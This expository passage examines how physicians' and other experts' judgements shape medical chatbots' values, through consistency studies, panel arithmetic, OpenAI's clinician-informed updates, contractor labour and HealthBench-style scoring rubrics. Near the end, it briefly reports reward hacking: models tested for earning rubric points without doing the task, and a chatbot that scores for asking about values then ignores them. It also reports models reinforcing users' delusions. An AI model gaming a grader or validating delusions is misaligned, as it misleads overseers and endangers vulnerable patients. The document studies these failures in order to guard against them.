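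Chandak and colleagues then gave each case to 12 language models, ten times each, using a setting that allows the answer to vary. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. In the three models tested, rewording a case changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, while reversing the values in it changed the recommendation 23% of the time, so ignoring the details does not fully explain the consistency. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one.

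Each physician answered a case only once, so the study can't show whether individual physicians are any less consistent than a model. Even if they are equally consistent, one model can advise many more patients than one physician can. Suppose 1,000 patients face a decision that splits physicians 18 to 7. If each saw a physician drawn at random from the panel, about 280 would hear the minority's recommendation. If they all asked the same model, nearly all would hear the same recommendation, and it could be either one. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. Asking the same chatbot again usually won't give a patient the second opinion that another doctor could.

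The random draw also has a drawback, because the advice patients get depends on which doctor they happen to see. A consistent chatbot could be fairer if people had good reason to accept its values. But the hospital's chatbot might be inconsistent too, because a model trained to imitate experts can reproduce their disagreements.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each adviser gave to the four principles. Most models fell within the range of the individual physicians, and the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a weight of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights are rough, since only half the models kept the same top value when other physicians relabelled which values each recommendation served. The relabelling had less effect on the comparison of models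 with the physician panel.

### The arithmetic of a small panel

The hospital has three physicians, not 25. Suppose that 60% of all physicians would support the woman on dialysis if she chose to stop, and the hospital picks three at random. A majority of the panel will oppose stopping if none or only one of the three supports it:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

If physicians were split 60/40 on a question and a hospital chose three of them at random, about 35% of such panels would have a majority for the view that most of the profession rejects. About 28% (0.6³ + 0.4³) would be unanimous one way or the other, and the hospital would see no sign that physicians are divided. Eight thousand replies from the same three people would record their views very precisely, but wouldn't show what other physicians think.

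Adding more physicians helps, as long as the hospital picks them at random from the whole profession. The last column of the table shows the results if it instead recruits from a group in which only 45% support stopping, perhaps because its members work mainly in intensive care.

| Panel size | Majority against stopping, random recruitment | Majority against stopping, biased recruitment |
|---|---|---|
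| 3 | 35% | 57% |
| 9 | 27% | 62% |
| 25 | 15% | 69% |
| 101 | 2% | 84% |

A larger panel is more likely to match the profession if the hospital recruits physicians at random. If recruitment is biased, adding physicians makes the panel more likely to match the group that the hospital drew from, so the hospital becomes more certain of the wrong answer. The hospital could not detect this bias from the replies and would have to compare its physicians with the profession as a whole.

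Both kinds of error affect the published panels. If VALUEPRISM's 25 physicians had been a random sample, an 18-to-7 split would be compatible with support from about 52% to 86% of the profession. But Chandak and colleagues recruited them mainly through academic medical centres, and each gave about an hour without pay. Jafari and colleagues note that experts' judgements also reflect their prior views on whether AI belongs in mental health care at all. Physicians who strongly oppose medical chatbots may be the least likely to volunteer to train one.

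### Whether experts should set the values

Even a perfectly representative panel of physicians would represent only physicians. In the PALMS experiment, two researchers chose the positions the model was to learn. Many people would rather trust a kidney specialist than a software company for advice about dialysis, and that preference is easiest to defend where the specialist knows or notices something that others miss.

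Chi and colleagues asked 94 US adults to judge the same kinds of reply as the counselling-trained raters. By majority vote, the adults spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. They also rated replies from a "friend" and from a "therapist" as about equally helpful, although the friend's replies endorsed the writer's view more and questioned it less. Training therefore helps people recognise endorsement, but it doesn't settle when a reply should endorse the writer's view, which may be right for someone whom others have treated badly.

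The moral philosopher Peter Singer went further in *Moral Experts* (1972), arguing that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, should reach sound moral conclusions more often than someone without those advantages. Physicians know more of the relevant facts because they have seen how people fare after stopping or continuing dialysis. But they may have less training in moral argument than a philosopher, and a busy clinic leaves them little time to think. If Singer is right, the hospital should at least give its physicians that time when they write the replies.

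Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its social role instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. A chatbot that advises patients might then have to be honest with them, keep their information confidential and respect an informed refusal, even if its developers or a particular user would prefer something else. This gives a different reason to consult professionals such as physicians, who know these norms well because they work under them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the role to negotiate its norms, which would include patients and their families. Physicians could then report the current norms without having the only say in what they should be.

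A study of philosophers gives some reason to doubt that expertise protects moral judgement from bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by causing one death. The order and wording of the puzzles influenced the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. Philosophers who reported expertise on those puzzles were no less influenced, and neither were participants whom the researchers made to pause and think. The puzzles were artificial and the participants were not clinicians, so physicians may judge familiar cases more consistently. Still, the hospital could guard against order effects at no cost by giving each physician the 80 messages in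 a different random order.

Physicians' values may also differ from their patients'. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cutler and colleagues, in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment were the strongest predictor of regional differences in health spending, ahead of patients' preferences. Regional spending is a crude measure that doesn't show what happened between any one doctor and patient, but the finding suggests that the care patients receive depends heavily on what local doctors believe. A chatbot trained on a few of those doctors could carry their beliefs to patients everywhere.

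In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the one true morality. He discusses looking for principles that people's outlooks already share, having people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, and combining their views through voting and deliberation. For the hospital, a committee of patients, relatives, nurses and physicians could decide how strongly the chatbot may urge someone to continue treatment, and the physicians could write replies within those limits.

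A fair procedure can still reach a bad decision, and somebody has to choose the procedure and the people who take part. It would also be a mistake to put medical facts to a vote. If a patient asks how long people usually live after stopping dialysis, the hospital needs the kidney specialist's answer. The case for relying on experts is therefore strong when the question is what will happen to the patient or how a reply is likely to affect her, but much weaker when it is how she should weigh a longer life against her wish to stop. The physicians' replies contain both predictions and judgments about how to weigh these things.

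### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a wider panel, but writing replies takes a lot of time. If a careful reply takes 20 minutes, one physician would need about 27 hours to write 80, and 25 physicians would need a total of about 667 hours. VALUEPRISM's whole panel needed only about 25 hours because the physicians chose between two prepared recommendations. The hospital could copy that design by asking a large panel to vote on the close calls, then have its three physicians write replies that reflect the result. The panel should include people from different specialties, regions and kinds of practice, and the hospital would need to follow up with those who don't respond, since they may differ from those who do.

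Patients, carers and community health workers could vote too. Jafari and colleagues point out that relying only on clinicians gives one group the power to decide a conflict of values without resolving it. They also expect that including a broader range of people would make the disagreement more complicated, so the hospital would spend more and get a less clear result.

A second approach keeps the disagreement in the data. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how people label errors in chatbots' medical answers, found low agreement even among the medical experts researchers usually bring in to settle disputes. It recommends treating their verdicts as one more view of the data instead of the final truth. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts for their clinical philosophy before they start, then storing it with each rating. The hospital could do the same with demonstrations by describing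 the physician's approach in a line added to each prompt. The model could then learn several distinct ways of answering instead of an unexplained mixture.

Labels have two drawbacks. Each physician wrote only about 27 replies, so the model would have few examples of each approach to learn from. And someone still has to decide which label to use when the woman on dialysis writes. Jafari and colleagues think that a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could choose in advance, but that a general chatbot cannot, because its next user might be either curious or in danger.

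The hospital could also have the chatbot pass a message to a nurse or doctor when its physicians disagree about that kind of message. This protects patients in the most contested cases, but it takes staff time, and the hospital might have to refer many messages. If it referred every case in which neither option had more than 70% support, it would refer 24 of VALUEPRISM's 50 dilemmas. The hospital would also miss some divided questions, because a panel of three is unanimous 28% of the time even when the profession splits 60 to 40.

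Chandak and colleagues raise the possibility of consulting several models with different priorities, which would take more computing time and slow the answers. Whoever picked the models and weighted their votes would be making a choice about values, and the models' combined advice might still be incoherent.

The remaining option is to follow the patient's stated values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether current models do this. The study gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

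The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their scores moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and two other models averaged 2. When a statement implied a direction, the scores moved that way 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Basu then tested six prompt changes on GPT-5.2. The model became somewhat more responsive when asked to score each treatment against several criteria or to declare its own default values, and slightly less responsive when asked to list the patient's values first. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

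This was a small pilot that ran each combination once and relied on the models to score their own advice. No one knows how far the scores should have moved, since a patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need the same tests as anyone else. But the results are a warning to the hospital that a chatbot can say "I understand that comfort matters most to you" and hardly change its advice. The developers could check for this by sending the chatbot the same message with opposite values and having physicians compare the advice.

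Relying on stated values also requires patients to know what they want, and some don't yet. For others, the wish to stop treatment is a symptom of depression. The woman on dialysis wrote only that she was tired and asked whether stopping would be wrong, so the chatbot would first have to ask what matters to her. Two of the three physicians would open with that question. A rule that her answer settles the matter puts autonomy above the other three principles, which some of VALUEPRISM's physicians would not always do.

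## Reports from systems trained with professionals

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to ChatGPT that resembles the hospital's plan on a much larger scale. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with it. The update changed how ChatGPT replies to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may be thinking of suicide, or who have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

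### Clinicians and ChatGPT

The clinicians came from a network OpenAI had assembled of nearly 300, who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, and these replies are expert-selected demonstrations. Others analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or advised on the general approach. The announcement doesn't give the number of people who did each job or the number of replies they wrote.

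OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. The company used the guides to train the model and track its performance, and it measured the results in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies that followed the guides, judged by software (earlier GPT-5, then updated) | Estimated drop in replies that broke the guides in real use |
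|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

The software's scores look much better than the clinicians' verdicts. In the software's tests, the share of replies that broke the guides fell from 73% to 8%, from 23% to 9% and from 50% to 3%, relative drops of 89%, 61% and 94%. Part of the gap may come from the baselines, since the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the software's tests compared it with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. The software also checked replies against the guides that had shaped the training, so a high score mainly shows that the model had learned the guides, whereas the clinicians may have been using broader criteria.

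OpenAI ran all three measurements. It chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It recruited the clinicians who graded the replies, though it calls them independent, and the announcement doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each reply.

The clinicians gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If they approved half of all replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If they approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way. The clinicians also had an easier task than the three psychiatrists who agreed so poorly, because they only had to say whether a reply was desirable instead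 of scoring it from 1 to 5.

These figures don't measure how much the clinicians' written replies contributed. OpenAI changed its guides, its model spec and other parts of the training at about the same time. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, which could affect the figures from real use. To measure the effect of the replies, OpenAI would have had to train a second copy of the model on everything except them, much as Kutasov and colleagues removed steps from Anthropic's process one at a time.

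With the update, OpenAI also took a position on questions that clinicians disagree about. In one of its published examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model tells him plainly that no outside force can do that. The rubric that clinicians wrote with Reese and colleagues might penalise this reply for challenging a delusion. Whichever side is right, OpenAI's choice affects many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of that would be about 1.35 million people.

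### Tests by others, and later updates

In most outside tests, newer models handle crises better than GPT-4o did. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing about it, even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

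Models from other companies improved too, so OpenAI's clinicians can't fully explain the trend. The other companies may have consulted their own clinicians, or the gains may come from better models in general. Transluce's comparison also covers two years of releases and doesn't isolate the October update. Transluce discloses that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on real use to make the invented users more realistic.

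mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release from a company that works with AI labs, reports that GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies in conversations about suicide. All the models did worse on eating disorders, which were not among the three areas OpenAI had chosen for its update. This would fit with clinical training that helps mainly where developers aim it, although mpathic puts the difference down to subtler warning signs.

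A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist got worse results when they played patients in conversations with ChatGPT-5. The Romanian tabloid Cancan described their test, done for King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, in *ChatGPT oferă sfaturi periculoase persoanelor cu probleme psihice, avertizează psihologii*. The chatbot congratulated someone who claimed to be the next Einstein. It also told a teacher with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feared she had hurt a child without noticing, to contact the school and the emergency services. That might be responsible advice for most people with that fear, but the experts thought it would probably only feed this woman's anxiety. A handful of role-plays can't show how common such mistakes are, and it is unclear whether the testers used the updated model.

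OpenAI has since given clinicians more say in the design of the system around the model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to a later one. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should take it into account. They contributed their professional judgement as design advice, not as replies for the model to copy. In the same post, OpenAI reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide or self-harm improved by 50% on its internal tests, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the change could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

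A later figure is easier to interpret. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI has a strong interest in such results because plaintiffs have filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attribute to GPT-4o, which the company has now retired.

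### Buying judgement by the hour

OpenAI assembled its own network of clinicians, but AI companies also buy expert judgement from firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor clients.

Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions based on situations from her own practice, sometimes posing as a patient and sometimes using the shorthand of an intake form. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Mercor's experts also grade answers against criteria they have agreed on with others in their field.

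Larger projects divide the work into smaller parts. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, belongs to a team of 40 that writes tasks about fictional cases, such as preparing a pupil's social history from interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers and a third adds information, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. This arrangement may be efficient, but the person who knows why a case is hard may never see how the model handled it.

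Pay varies widely. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint gives rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. If Mercor's daily figures are right, the average contractor earns about $133 a day, so most must earn much less than the dermatologist's top rate, work short hours, or both. Rates can also fall during a project. *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*, a critical commentary by Nolan, cites workers whose pay for the same tasks dropped from $30 an hour to $16.

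Contractors often don't know whom they are working for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project after losing her marketing work to AI. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy, but it deprives experts of information that affects how they should answer. A physician would explain stopping dialysis differently to a frightened patient than to a junior doctor, and if she doesn't know which of them will read her reply, it may suit neither.

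Recruitment also influences whose judgement the companies record. Much of the work goes to people who have lost jobs or need extra income. One lawyer in the Wall Street Journal article takes it on when her own practice is quiet, and Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of training AI as from 40 hours with families. A physician who has a full clinic and doesn't need the money is less likely to apply. Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral, which probably brings in people who resemble those already there. An AI interviewer then screens the applicants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, and that AI interviewers assess pacing and enunciation as well as answers. Speaking fluently on camera may have little to do with good clinical judgement.

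The terms of the work can affect the experts' answers. A communications specialist told bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under that rule, an expert who stops to reconsider a hard case loses money. Projects can also end abruptly. Mercor paused Katya's project after two days and then cancelled it. Vermes reports in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* that a philosophy PhD who had joined at $55 an hour lost her contract after two weeks.

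These accounts come from a small number of workers, many of them anonymous, and they don't show that contractors judge cases differently from colleagues who never apply. But if recruitment does favour people with certain views, having a large workforce won't correct for it.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a related problem to CNN. To make a model funnier, the company hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and criteria for judging them. But people disagree about what is funny, and Foody concluded that Mercor needed experts who understood humour in different places. It is easier to mistake three physicians' views on how hard to press a patient for a general standard than to make that mistake with one magazine's taste in comedy.

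### From writing answers to writing criteria

In Katya's project, each contractor wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Many developers now value the list more than the answer. A programming model can learn by trial and error because a computer can check whether its code runs, but there is no such check for a financial analysis or a reply to a patient. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网.

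HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, shows how the criteria work. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. A language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations from kinds of situation that physicians had listed. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion states one expectation and carries a positive or negative number of points, and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The points run from −10 to 10, and the usual grader is another language model, GPT-4.1.

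If w_i is the number of points for criterion i, and m_i is 1 when a reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

score = Σ_i w_i m_i / Σ_{w_i > 0} w_i

The score's denominator is the highest total a reply could earn. Suppose the palliative care doctor and the kidney specialist agree on six criteria for replies to the woman on dialysis, but each decides separately how many points each criterion is worth. Reply A suggests ways to make her sessions easier and urges her to continue them, while reply B asks what matters to her and accepts that she may stop.

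| Criterion | Points from palliative care doctor | Points from kidney specialist | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to see her kidney doctor before missing a session | 9 | 9 | met | met |
| Suggests changes that could make sessions easier | 4 | 8 | met | – |
| Asks about signs of depression | 6 | 8 | met | – |
| Asks what matters most to her | 7 | 4 | – | met |
| States that stopping can be a reasonable choice | 8 | 4 | – | met |
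| Urges her to continue | −8 | −2 | met | – |

With the palliative care doctor's points, reply A scores 32% (11 out of 34) and reply B scores 71%. With the kidney specialist's points, A scores 70% and B scores 52%. The two doctors chose the same criteria, which any grader could mark easily, and agreed on which were good and which were bad, so their values differ only in how many points they gave each criterion.

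A demonstration doesn't include such numbers, so the developers can't tell which sentence of a physician's reply she considered most important. A rubric records that. It also lists mistakes to avoid, which a good reply can only leave out. It allows any wording that meets the criteria, and developers can apply it to replies that no physician has seen, including the model's own bad ones. DAgger needs an expert to return after every round of training, whereas a physician can write a rubric once and a model can then use it to grade thousands of attempts.

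But experts have found the numbers hard to supply since MYCIN. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians weighted their criteria without clearly explaining why one mattered more than another. *GAPS* instead generates criteria from medical guidelines. This should work well for questions such as when chest pain needs an ambulance, but guidelines are less likely to include how many points a longer life is worth against a patient's wish to stop treatment.

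When a physician breaks a good reply into parts, some of what makes it good is also lost. Reply B in the table would earn the same score if it asked the woman what matters to her only in its last line, after three paragraphs of advice that ignored the question. Simply adding up points also lets several small courtesies make up for a serious omission. Chiao told CNN that long experience gives a doctor a gut feeling that goes beyond the history, the lab values and the patient's words. She would find it hard to write that feeling down as a criterion, though some of it might show in the replies she writes.

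Raters also have to interpret the criteria. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which vague criteria led raters to read them differently or fall back on a general impression. HealthBench offers little help in resolving such differences, because 94.1% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had exactly two physician graders, which left no majority when they disagreed.

A single average score can hide the results physicians most want to know. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% and psychosis 0.9%, or about three conversations. A model could fail all three with little change in its overall score.

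OpenAI's later test, presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), addresses some of these problems. It is a set of mental health conversations that the company built with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. This makes one person's priorities less likely to decide a score. More than a quarter of the 1,215 conversations are emergencies. OpenAI also asked 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support for their views, but only on non-acute conversations, and it treated those views as a supplement to clinical judgement. Diario TI cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results.

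### Demonstrations in a 2026 training pipeline

Developers use rubrics in training as well as in tests such as HealthBench and MentalHealthBench. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes the use of rubrics to train Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that Reflection built mainly for coding, reasoning and work with software tools. Reflection trained one model for those tasks and another for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. Each went through a short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Reflection then combined the two.

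For the technical model, the demonstrations taught the format of conversations, the syntax for using tools and habits of reasoning. An earlier version of Beam wrote them, and the developers kept those that passed checks for correctness and quality. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, wrote their answers by hand. The second model trained on a wider set of demonstrations, but 58% of the examples came from the technical set and only 1.6% were specifically about safety. People wrote some of the examples about the model's identity. For questions about long documents, outside firms supplied tasks with human-written rubrics, an openly available model wrote several answers to each, and the developers kept the highest-scoring one if it was good enough. People therefore influenced the choice of these answers through the rubrics but did not write them.

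The later stage relies more on rubrics. Beam practised tasks from many occupations, with finance and health care among the largest sectors, and produced reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Outside firms supplied some of the tasks. A model wrote others, along with rubrics that gave each criterion points according to its professional consequences. A judging model scored the finished work, and the reward was 1 if the score passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't. The developers also tested each task with models that had seen the rubric and tried to earn points without doing the job. Separate judges then compared whether the work met the criteria with whether it achieved its purpose. The hospital would need a similar check, because a chatbot could earn points for asking the woman what matters to her and then ignore her answer.

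Demonstrations still matter in this pipeline because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. An early version of Beam almost never admitted that it didn't know a fact. Before rewarding such admissions, the developers fine-tuned it on examples in which about two-thirds of the answers declined to guess. Their report gives an approximate rule for what happens next. If π is the share of replies that show some behaviour, and L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π), then

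dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training method and g measures how much better the behaviour scores than its alternatives. At equal g, a behaviour that appears in 40% of replies at first gains ground about 24 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A related formula predicted the gains in reward across 318 of Reflection's training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

If the rule holds for a medical chatbot, the physicians' replies and their rubric would affect its values differently. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the chatbot opens with the question about hopes 60% of the time and with the explanation 40% of the time, as the physicians did. If the rubric scores both openings equally, g is close to zero and the split should persist. If someone has added seven points for asking what matters to her, the explanation will become steadily rarer as an opening.
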